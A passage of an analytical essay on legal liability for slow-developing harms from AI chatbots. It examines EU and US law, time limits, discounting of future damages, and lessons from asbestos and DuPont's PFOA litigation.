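One objection is that claimants would have less reason to uncover what companies knew, and uncovering this is among the main public benefits of negligence suits. Ramakrishnan answers that claimants will investigate anyway, as the early suits against OpenAI suggest, because evidence of serious wrongdoing increases damages.

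Product liability could serve some of the same purposes as negligence law, but it covers only products that someone has sold or distributed commercially. If a thief stole a model from a developer's poorly protected servers and used it to hurt people, product liability would not apply, but negligence law could.

### A slow harm with no obvious malfunction

The proposed doctrine works much less well for the student. If she sent the chatbot 40 messages on 250 evenings a year, her transcript would contain 60,000 replies after six years, and every one might be kind and sensible. Her complaint is that the chatbot was always available and agreeable, and rarely suggested that she call a friend. No crime or intentional tort resembles this behavior, and it isn't clear that users expect anything different.

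A court could treat the whole pattern as the malfunction, but it would then need a standard for how much agreement or companionship is too much. The injury is also weak evidence that someone was at fault. Barrels rarely fall from windows unless someone has been careless, but people often become depressed without anyone being at fault.

The company's own experiments would be better evidence than her transcript. Suppose it randomly gave one million users a more agreeable version of the chatbot and another million the ordinary version. A year later, 52,000 people in the first group and 50,000 in the second are depressed. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, so the student could use the experiment to show that the agreeable design was harmful and that the company was careless to keep it after seeing the results.

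She would still have trouble proving causation. The design harmed about 2,000 of the 52,000 depressed users in the first group, so the probability that it harmed any one of them is about 4 per cent. *Zuchowicz* supports inferring causation when carelessness raises the risk of an injury and that injury follows, but the plaintiff there had a rare disease, and medical experts had ruled out its other known causes. If a court applied the same reasoning to depression, all 52,000 users could get their claims to a jury, although the design had injured only 2,000.

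### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, addresses the difficulty of proving a defect in complex technology. It covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old 1985 rules, unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product. England, outside the EU, still has a 1987 statute that is based on the old rules and does not clearly cover software.

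Under the directive, software is a product even if customers use it only over the internet, but information is not. The preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, names AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers.

In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. When a chatbot recommends the wrong dose, national courts will have to decide whether that is a fault in the software or merely bad information, like the newspaper's.

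A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every possible side effect, and it remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected and harmful behaviour. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. This could matter a great deal for AI, since millions of people may use the same model.

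The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once a claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. This may include summaries that the company has to write for the purpose. American claimants can already demand a defendant's documents before trial, so the change is greater in countries such as Germany, where claimants have had much weaker rights to them. The directive also includes several presumptions, each of which the company can rebut:

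| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company did not disclose the evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
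| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The second presumption can apply to a product that lacks activity logs the law requires, so a company cannot gain by leaving them out. The third, which the Council illustrates with an exploding glass bottle, closely resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

The last presumption is the most important for AI. A claimant does not have to explain how the system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in causing the harm, is "likely". The European Union did not define the word, but the preamble contrasts it with the "high degree of probability" that national courts often demand. The presumption should therefore help claimants most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally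 be firmly convinced.

Some of this would help the student. Medically recognised damage to psychological health counts as personal injury, so her depression qualifies, and a court could order the company to disclose its experiments. But if the best evidence gives a 4 per cent probability that the design made her ill, the design is not a likely cause in any ordinary sense of the word.

The company would also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is narrower for software than for a bottle, because the defect must remain undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A company that can still update its chatbot therefore has to keep up with new research. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

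The directive would not help the hospital that lost $40 million to hackers, because only individuals can claim. It also excludes open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, and this exclusion may cover some open-weight models. It offers no compensation for purely financial losses, or for privacy breaches or discrimination alone, so people whose political opinions had shifted would have no claim either.

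### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier under each country's own rules. EU governments and the European Parliament could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

In a case like the skipped test, the proposal would have required the claimant to prove that the developer had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output. For AI systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link between the breach and the output excessively difficult to prove.

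Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems before anyone sued. The proposal covered businesses as well as individuals, and any damage that national law recognised, including discrimination. The hospital could therefore have used it, if it had known whose model was involved. The student would have gained less, because she would still have had to prove that the chatbot's replies caused her depression.

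### Bills in the United States

Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue AI developers, and others would restrict what states can do. In September 2025, Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has since drafted another bill to help people sue developers for damages.

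The main bipartisan draft in the House, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026, would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes these as state laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and also override state AI laws.

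None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate rejected an earlier attempt to limit the states in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

States have passed laws that bear on proof. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. California and New York also require the largest developers to adopt and publish safety protocols. A claimant could cite a company's failure to follow its protocol as evidence of carelessness, although these protocols concern catastrophes, not gradual damage to mental health.

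A federal limit on state AI laws could affect lawsuits as well as statutes, depending on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during heart surgery. Federal law barred states from adding their own safety "requirements" for such devices, and the Supreme Court held that the duties enforced through tort claims counted as requirements. The patient's case therefore failed without a court deciding whether the catheter was defective. If Congress used similar language for AI, a claimant with good evidence of a defect could lose in the same way, unless the new law expressly preserved tort claims or created a federal right to sue.

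## What happens to a claim when the harm takes years to appear?

A claimant with good evidence can also lose by suing too late. Legislatures wrote most time limits with sudden injuries in mind, but the victim of a slow injury may not know about it for years.

### When the clock starts

The limitation period for an injury claim in the United States is generally a year or two, according to RAND, a research institute that has studied asbestos lawsuits since the early 1980s. Suppose the student who began confiding in a chatbot at nineteen has two years to sue. If the period runs from her first use, it expires when she is twenty-one, four years before her diagnosis.

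Most American states now apply a discovery rule to latent diseases, so the limitation period begins only when the victim knows, or reasonably should know, of the injury. Under that rule, the student would have until she was twenty-seven to sue. But the company could argue that she should have recognised the problem at twenty-two, when she was already sleeping badly and avoiding her friends. If a court agreed, her time would have run out at twenty-four. In many states the limitation period does not run while the victim is a child, so someone like K.G.M., who sued at about 17, has an advantage over a person who started using the product as an adult.

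A repose period is harsher, because it runs from the sale or the act whether or not anyone has noticed an injury. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), homeowners in North Carolina learned in 2009 that their well water contained industrial solvents. The company they blamed had sold the site in 1987, and the state had a ten-year repose period. A federal pollution law imposes the discovery rule on state limitation periods, but the Supreme Court held that it does not override repose periods. The homeowners' claim had therefore expired about twelve years before they learned of the contamination.

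There are respectable reasons for a final cut-off. Tulibacka (2025), in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, mentions the loss of evidence over time and the need of companies and insurers to close their books and estimate what they might owe. European legal systems balance these reasons against the victim's interests in different ways:

| Claim | Ordinary period | Final cut-off |
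|---|---|---|
| New EU directive, defective product | Three years from knowledge | Ten years from the product's release, or 25 for latent personal injury |
| England, defective product | Three years from injury or knowledge | Ten years from supply |
| England, negligence causing personal injury | Three years from injury or knowledge, which a judge may extend | None |
| Germany, negligence causing personal injury | Three years from the end of the year in which the victim learned of the claim | 30 years from the act |

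Under the European Union's directive, the three years start only when the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The three-year period therefore doesn't run while the person cannot tell whose AI system did the harm, but the ten-year period does. The ten-year cut-off extends to 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for the victim to sue in time.

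### Slow illness and hidden illness

A recent French case shows why the 25-year rule may not help the student. A woman known as LF received a Sanofi Pasteur vaccine in March 2003. Her symptoms began in 2004, and doctors identified a muscle disease in 2008 (Dilworth, 2026, *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*). She waited until about 2015 to apply to a compensation scheme, which found no causal link, and sued Sanofi about three years later. French courts held that she was too late under the EU's old product liability rules, which had the same three-year and ten-year limits but no exception for latent injuries.

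An adviser to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, took her side. According to the court's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025), the adviser thought that an absolute ten-year limit violated the rights of people with progressive illnesses, and that the three-year period should start only when the illness had stopped getting worse. The court rejected both ideas in March 2026. According to Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive*, the judges said that a victim can stop the ten-year period from running by starting proceedings early, for example by asking a court to declare the company liable before the full extent of the damage is known.

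LF's illness was progressive but not hidden. The student's decline would also be visible from the beginning, at least in retrospect, so a court might well refuse to call it latent. The new directive does not define "latent", and Tulibacka expects national laws to settle its meaning. She also notes that some diseases take longer than 25 years to appear.

### A chatbot that changes every month

Repose periods depend on a product having a date of sale. A car built in 2027 is much the same car in 2037, but a company may alter a chatbot every few weeks.

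Under the directive, the ten years start again when someone substantially modifies a product. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, an update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the company did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and it must also alter the hazard, add a new one or raise the level of risk. The directive's preamble applies the same principle to an AI system that changes through continuous learning.

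Suppose a company launches a chatbot in January 2027 and updates it monthly. If a court treats it as one product and finds no update substantial, the cut-off for claims is January 2037, even for a person who opened an account in 2035. The test also gives the company a reason to list as many future changes as possible in its first risk assessment, since a change foreseen there does not move the cut-off.

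The student would have used about 72 versions in six years. If version 40 was a substantial modification, she would have longer to sue over it, but she would have to show that version 40 and later versions harmed her, rather than the first 39. Some American courts avoid this problem by treating repeated harmful conduct as one continuing wrong, so the time limit for suing starts when the conduct stops.

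### What is left to examine

Even a claim filed on time may come after the evidence has gone. To test what a chatbot would have said to the student, an expert would need the model's weights, the company's hidden instructions to it, the filters around it and the record of her earlier chats. With the weights alone, the expert would be testing a somewhat different product. With all of these, the expert could run the same conversation many times, since a model's answers vary.

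Companies retire models quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than two years after its release. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which is useful but would not survive its bankruptcy. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years, but automatic logs for only six months unless another rule requires longer. A victim who sues close to the directive's 25-year cut-off could therefore find that the company lawfully deleted everything relevant long before.

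The directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence does not clearly solve this. It covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include logs that a company deleted on a routine schedule. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, but generally only if the company could already expect a lawsuit at the time.

Ten trusts that compensate asbestos victims planned to destroy most data about a claim one year after resolving it, according to an October 2025 opinion published by the Delaware Courts. Johnson & Johnson and other companies objected that they needed the data to defend thousands of cases, as Bloomberg Law's *Asbestos Claims Data Retention Probed by Top Delaware Court* (2026) reported. The companies won at first, but in August 2026 the state's highest court ordered the case dismissed because they had not identified a specific enough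 future claim, according to Mealey's *Delaware High Court Allows Asbestos Trusts To Implement Document Retention Policies* (2026). The ruling concerned one type of court order, but a future victim of a chatbot who is not yet ill could not identify a specific claim either.

A legislature could prevent much of this loss of evidence by requiring developers to keep a sealed copy of each model version they release for 25 years. Evidence about the user is harder to preserve, because people are unlikely to remember in 2050 how a student was sleeping in 2030.

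### What a distant lawsuit is worth today

Delay also weakens the threat of liability before anyone is hurt, because a company cares less about money it may have to pay in twenty years than about money it must pay now. Shavell's basic formula leaves time out, but it is easy to add. Let p be the chance that the company will have to pay, H the harm, A the company's assets when the claim arrives, r the yearly return it could earn on its money and t the delay in years. The value today of the threat is:

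L = p × min(H, A) / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a product will cause $1 billion of harm in 20 years, and the company can afford the whole bill but has a 30 per cent chance of having to pay it. The expected payment is $300 million. At a return of 10 per cent a year, a dollar invested now grows to $6.73 in 20 years, so the company could cover the expected payment by setting aside about $45 million today.

Governments usually discount future harm to the public less steeply than companies do. At 2 per cent a year, the same $1 billion of harm is worth about $673 million today. A safeguard that cost $100 million and prevented all of it would leave society about $573 million better off, but the company would lose $55 million by buying it.

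| Delay | Threat to the company, at 10 per cent | Harm to society, at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $1,000 million |
| 10 years | $116 million | $820 million |
| 20 years | $45 million | $673 million |
| 40 years | $7 million | $453 million |

Easier rules of proof would close only a small part of this gap. Even if every victim won (p = 1), the threat would be worth only $149 million after a 20-year delay. The result depends heavily on the company's discount rate. The original threat would be worth $113 million at 5 per cent and about $8 million at 20 per cent, which is closer to what investors in a risky young company might demand.

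In principle, a court could cancel the effect of delay by adding interest from the date of the careless act. At 10 per cent a year for 20 years, $1 billion of harm would require an award of $6.7 billion, which many companies could not pay. A company's shareholders may also lose money before any judgment. If a study links its product to an illness, investors may sell its shares at once, and managers who own shares will lose money too. But this affects those managers only if someone does the study while they are still at the company.

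### When the company cannot pay

The A in the formula is what the company will own when the claim arrives, and after 20 years that may be nothing. When A. L. Burbank, a company with asbestos liabilities, went bankrupt in 2013, victims filed claims of nearly $28 million. The official in charge of the bankruptcy recovered $5,000, according to Crowell & Moring's *Where Are They Now, Part Seven*.

In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell showed that a company unable to pay in full for the harm it causes takes too little care, has too much reason to engage in risky activities and has less reason to buy liability insurance. The choice of legal rule makes some difference. Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm, and a $3 million precaution would cut its probability from 10 to 5 per cent. The precaution is worth buying, because it prevents $5 million of expected harm.

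Under strict liability, the company pays for an accident whether or not it takes the precaution, so the precaution saves it 5 per cent of what it owns. It will spend $3 million on the precaution only if it owns more than $60 million. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves 10 per cent of what it owns and will take the precaution if it owns more than $30 million.

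In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the more profitable release would cause $5 trillion in damage and the other $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the more profitable release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. This is partly why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers could tell its leaders that good safety practice offers some protection against bankruptcy, which they could not say under strict liability.

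Long delays remove much of this advantage. If the $100 million accident were 20 years away, avoiding a 10 per cent chance of paying for it would be worth only $1.5 million today at a 10 per cent discount rate. The company would therefore not spend $3 million on the precaution under either rule, even if it were rich enough to pay every victim in full.

### Asbestos before the lawsuits

Asbestos has been the longest test of liability for harm that takes years to appear. American shipyards, builders and factories used this fire-resistant mineral for most of the twentieth century. People who inhaled its fibres could develop cancer or asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, usually decades later. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites estimates that between 27 million and 100 million Americans had contact with the mineral.

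Scientists recognised asbestos as a cause of asbestosis as early as 1900, and by 1960 they had established its link with mesothelioma. According to RAND, lawyers in the first successful lawsuits produced evidence that several large manufacturers had known of the danger since the 1930s and had concealed it from their workers.

At first, time limits protected asbestos manufacturers. Many state courts held that a worker's injury had occurred at first exposure, so the period for suing had ended long before the worker fell ill. Clarence Borel, who had worked with asbestos insulation for more than 30 years, sued several manufacturers and died before the verdict. The jury awarded $79,436 in 1971, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, a page by Motley Rice, a law firm that represents asbestos victims. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict, applying strict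 liability to a latent disease and holding each manufacturer liable for the whole injury.

If a manufacturer in 1935 had known that it would owe $1 billion in 1975, the present value of that debt would have been only $22 million at a 10 per cent discount rate. In reality, the manufacturer had good reason to think it would never have to pay.

### How the courts changed the rules

The discovery rule let sick workers sue, but it created a problem for those who were not yet sick. An X-ray might show scars around a worker's lungs that caused no symptoms. In most states the time limit for suing began to run when the scars were discovered, and under the traditional rule a person could sue only once for the same wrong. A worker who sued over the scars could not sue again after developing cancer, and one who waited for cancer might miss the deadline.

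Many states responded with a "two-disease" rule, which allows a second lawsuit if cancer appears. Courts in Massachusetts, Chicago and Baltimore set up inactive dockets, where workers without symptoms could register a claim and keep it on hold until they became ill. In California, the time limit for suing does not start until the disease affects a person's ability to do their usual work.

These rules would also suit slow AI harms. A user with mild symptoms could register a claim while the records still existed, and pursue it only if they became seriously ill. The difficulty is that many people might register. In asbestos litigation, law firms organised mass screenings of workers, and ten firms filed about three-quarters of the claims in 1995. Manufacturers often settled hundreds of weak and strong cases together because fighting each one would have cost more.

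By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims, and defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, found that claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar. Defence costs took 31 cents, and the claimants' own lawyers and other expenses took 27. Claimants received roughly $40,000 each on average, although payments varied widely. People without cancer made about 90 per cent of new claims, and there is some evidence that most of them could still carry out their daily activities.

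### Bankruptcies and trusts

Johns-Manville, once the largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It was still solvent, but it faced thousands of lawsuits and could not tell how many more would follow. Researchers could not tell either. RAND compares projections from the early 1980s, which put the number of cancers among asbestos workers between 1985 and 2009 anywhere from about 39,000, in a study under contract with Johns-Manville, to about 229,000, in a study for the Department of Labor that counted more types of cancer.

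The company's solution became a model for others, and Congress wrote it into bankruptcy law in 1994. A company transfers money, shares and insurance to a trust, which takes over all its present and future asbestos claims. The company can then keep operating without further asbestos lawsuits. Victims apply to the trust with evidence of their illness and work history and do not have to go to court. By 2011, about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos, and 60 trusts held about $37 billion, according to GAO. The trusts had paid 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, or about $5,300 per claim, though one person could claim from several trusts.

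Trusts have to save money for people who are not yet ill, so most pay only a fraction of what they consider a claim to be worth. In 2002 David Austern, who ran the Manville trust's claims operation, told the Senate that the trust had paid about 500,000 claimants so far and was paying 5 per cent of a claim's value, or $5,000 on a claim worth $100,000 (Austern 2002). The rate is now 5.1 per cent, according to Nemeroff Law's *Asbestos Trust Funds & Mesothelioma Payouts*. Motley Rice reports that the trust settled 13,572 claims in 2024 for about $49.5 million, an average of $3,650.

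Later victims have often been paid less than earlier ones. *Dubious Distribution*, a paper by Scarcella and Kelso for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that 21 of the 35 asbestos trusts operating in early 2008 had since cut their payment rates, to an average of 60 per cent of that year's level. Scarcella and Kelso feared that the money would run out. Simmons Hanly Conroy, a law firm that represents victims, estimates in *Asbestos Trust Funds* that $30 billion remained in August 2026 and says that this is enough for everyone. Both the Chamber and the firm have an interest in this dispute.

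Bankruptcy can also add to the delay. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building products company, moved its asbestos liabilities into a subsidiary, Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Mesothelioma, an asbestos-related cancer, usually kills within two years of diagnosis. More than eight years after the filing, people with the disease complained that Bestwall had shown no interest in agreeing a plan to pay them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee* (2026).

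Much of the cost of the earlier bankruptcies fell on people who had made no decisions about asbestos. The bankruptcies led to 52,000 to 60,000 job losses, according to an estimate published by the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2003). The retirement accounts of workers at the bankrupt companies lost about a quarter of their value on average.

### Did the courts adapt in time?

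There is a good case that they adapted. McGovern's *The Evolution of Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Distribution Plans* cites a historical scheme that includes a phase called "adaptation and maturity". Judges and legislatures changed nearly every rule that had kept sick workers out of court, and lawsuits exposed what the manufacturers had hidden. The system still works for new victims. Claimants filed 4,244 asbestos lawsuits in 2025, the most since 2017, partly because of claims over talc in cosmetics, according to a consultancy's count reported in Legal Newsline (2026).

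But American asbestos use peaked in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision and about four decades after manufacturers knew of the danger. By then millions of people had inhaled the fibres, and no later change in the rules could prevent the illnesses that some of them would develop. RAND cites a projection of about 89,000 more mesothelioma cases in the United States between 2005 and 2049. Asbestos use did fall after 1973, but federal workplace safety rules were introduced at about the same time, so the decline cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

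Carroll and colleagues doubt that the later litigation deterred much either. After the main manufacturers went bankrupt, claimants turned to companies with a weaker connection to asbestos, and by 2002 they had sued at least 8,400 organisations. If managers think lawsuits have little to do with their conduct, they have no reason to change it.

The courts therefore adapted enough for many victims to receive some compensation, but too late to protect most of them from harm. A manufacturer in 1935 could expect the time limits to defeat a worker's claim, whereas an AI developer today knows that many courts will hear a claim over a latent illness. That raises p in the formula, but it doesn't change the discount rate or the risk of a future bankruptcy.

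Asbestos also left better evidence than a chatbot would. A doctor can link mesothelioma to asbestos 40 years after the exposure, even if the employer's records are gone, but could not link the student's depression to the chatbot by examining her at sixty.

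## Does the threat of lawsuits make companies prevent slow harms?

It is hard to test the theory that lawsuits far in the future do little to make a company careful, because researchers can rarely see what managers expected to pay or which precautions they rejected. Most of the useful evidence is about toxic chemicals. One study uses a single company's internal documents, and several others statistically analyze how firms behaved when the rules about who pays for pollution or illness changed.

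### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont, the defendant in the C8 case, was large, solvent and well regarded. It released PFOA (C8) from 1951 to 2013. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of documents from the lawsuits to work out whether releasing it made financial sense for the company at the time.

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical does not break down and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers, and two of the babies were born with eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not warn the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby towns, and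 tests found PFOA in it.

Executives met that May to consider three options. Shapira and Zingales estimated what each was worth in 1984 money:

| Option | Cost to DuPont | Harm to neighbours' health |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | About $1.1 billion in lost profit | None from new emissions |
| Keep using PFOA and burn the waste | $18.8 million | Much reduced |
| Keep using PFOA and change nothing | Any later fines and damages | At least $369 million |

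The harm figure is deliberately low because it covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest the plant and leaves out all environmental damage. Burning the waste was therefore clearly the best choice for society. DuPont instead kept handling the waste as before and more than doubled production.

Between 1997 and 2017, the company's fines, settlements and promised medical research and monitoring totalled about $1.1 billion. Discounted at 9.8 per cent, the 1984 interest rate on short-term government debt, they were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. Spending $18.8 million to avoid them would have made financial sense only if the executives thought the chance of having to pay was above 19 per cent. If the full amount had been due immediately, a 2 per cent chance would have been enough.

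Shapira and Zingales doubt that anyone at DuPont thought the chance was as high as 19 per cent, because the claimants needed so much luck. A farmer whose cattle were dying happened to have a family connection to a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that claimants could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical check-ups after exposure to a poison, even if they were not yet ill. The claimants' lawyers spent settlement money on the health survey that led to the C8 findings. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 per cent.

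This is the weakest part of the study. Almost any successful lawsuit looks improbable if one lists afterwards everything that went right, and somebody else might have exposed PFOA by another route. Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind, or whether they thought about probabilities. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm people. The memo of the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although the memo left out important findings. DuPont is also a single case, so it can show how deterrence fails but not how often it does.

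Fear for their own reputations would not have given the decision-makers much reason to act either. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention to PFOA, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. The coverage did not link the other ten to the chemical.

### Moving the danger to smaller firms

DuPont could afford to pay its victims. A company can also reduce its exposure by leaving dangerous work to a firm with little to lose. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of Kepone, a pesticide, to a small company run by two of its former employees. As Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, recount, Kepone dust soon covered the floor of the plant, and the government fined the small company $3.8 million. It never paid, because it was worth $32 at the time. (Allied did not escape entirely, since a federal judge fined it $13.2 million in 1976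 for its own discharges into the same river.)

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when changes in the law made it easier to recover damages for latent disease. Entry was especially high in industries where workers' long-term exposure to toxic substances could make firms liable for large damages. They argue that the long gap between exposure and illness gives a company many ways to avoid paying. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, likewise found that firms facing such claims did less of their production in-house, while small firms took on more of it.

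Both studies infer companies' motives from patterns in their behavior. New federal workplace safety rules from the same period may also have changed which firms did dangerous work. Not every company responds by shedding risky operations, either. *Growing Out of Trouble?* reports that when scientists identified new carcinogens in workplaces, the affected firms tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if their finances were weak. That may leave more money for victims, but it doesn't make the original work safer.

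### Strict liability and chemical spills

American states have their own laws on cleaning up toxic sites. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable for the cost, and by 1995, 40 did. The rest required proof of negligence. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) used these differences to study the number of chemical spills that companies and others reported to the federal government over those nine years.

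The results varied by chemical. For one group of solvents, the liability rule made no detectable difference. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms appeared to cause a disproportionate share of spills in the strict-liability states. One would expect this if strict liability mainly influences companies with enough assets to pay.

A simple comparison between states can mislead, because those with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin allowed for this in their 1999 paper, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. In another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, they report that it also made spills less frequent. They also suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier production, without necessarily growing in number.

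The improvement appears only after a statistical correction, so it depends on how well the model accounts for each state's choice of law. The spill records seldom named the company responsible, so the comparison is between states rather than individual firms. These papers are fairly good evidence that liability can make chemical companies more careful, but a spill is a sudden event with a date and a place, so they provide little evidence about harm that nobody notices for decades.

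### When a parent company no longer has to pay

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up a toxic site left by its insolvent subsidiary. Before the ruling, federal courts in some regions had readily held parents liable, while courts in other regions already did so only in narrow circumstances. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in the two groups of regions before and after the decision. Their data covered 1994 to 2003 and included 6,953 parent companies, with an average of nearly three factories each.

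Where parent companies gained protection, factories released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to equipment or production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the factories were not simply making more goods. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, where a parent's protection matters most.

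This is the most convincing of the statistical studies, because the Supreme Court changed the rule for some factories and left it much the same for others. It still has limits. Companies report their own emissions, although a government audit found their estimates accurate to within 3 per cent in most industries. Regulators may also have pursued failing subsidiaries less once they could no longer hold the parent companies liable. And the claims were for cleaning up land, so nobody had to prove what made a person ill.

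A 2008 ruling against Apex Oil moved the law in the opposite direction, making it harder for companies to shed some cleanup duties through bankruptcy and leaving their lenders to bear more of the cost. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that companies close to bankruptcy cut their emissions of the relevant chemicals after the ruling.

Large, solvent companies therefore seem to respond to liability when the harm is quick to appear and easy to trace. DuPont's conduct suggests that they may not respond when they would have to pay only decades later. Firms with little capital have less reason to respond even to claims that come quickly, unless a parent company or lender with money at stake makes them. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that already expects to owe more than it owns may gamble on an even riskier project, because success could save it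 and it has little more to lose.

None of these studies is about AI companies, but the same structure could arise in AI. For example, a small firm might build a companion app on a large developer's model. If courts held only the small firm liable, the developer would have less reason to make the model safer, even though it is best able to do so.

### The incentive not to find out

Liability can also affect how much a company chooses to learn about the dangers of its product. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to further study PFOA exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales also describe workshops at which a company lawyer taught employees what not to write down. Recipients of a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

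In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that the rules on causation reward manufacturers for not researching whether their products are harmful. Claimants must prove that a product can cause their illness, but the manufacturer is usually in the best position to do the research. If it does none, claimants may have no case.

Suppose a chatbot has been on sale for a year, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it damages its users' health. If it does, it has already caused $100 million of harm and will cause another $400 million. A $5 million study would show whether the chatbot is harmful, and if it is, a $30 million redesign would prevent the future harm. Past victims would recover all their losses if they had the study as evidence, but without it victims would recover only a tenth.

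| Company's choice | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| No study | $10 million | $100 million |
| Study, and redesign if the product is harmful | $31 million | $31 million |

The company saves $21 million by staying ignorant, and society loses $69 million. A company that cared only about money would not do the study.

Wagner proposed presuming causation when a manufacturer had failed to carry out basic safety tests, and letting the manufacturer prove otherwise. Margaret Berger, another law professor, went further in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). She proposed making a company liable for failing to develop and disclose important information about its product's risks, without requiring injured people to prove general causation. If the chatbot company had to compensate every victim unless it did the study, it would do the study, because skipping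 it would cost at least $100 million.

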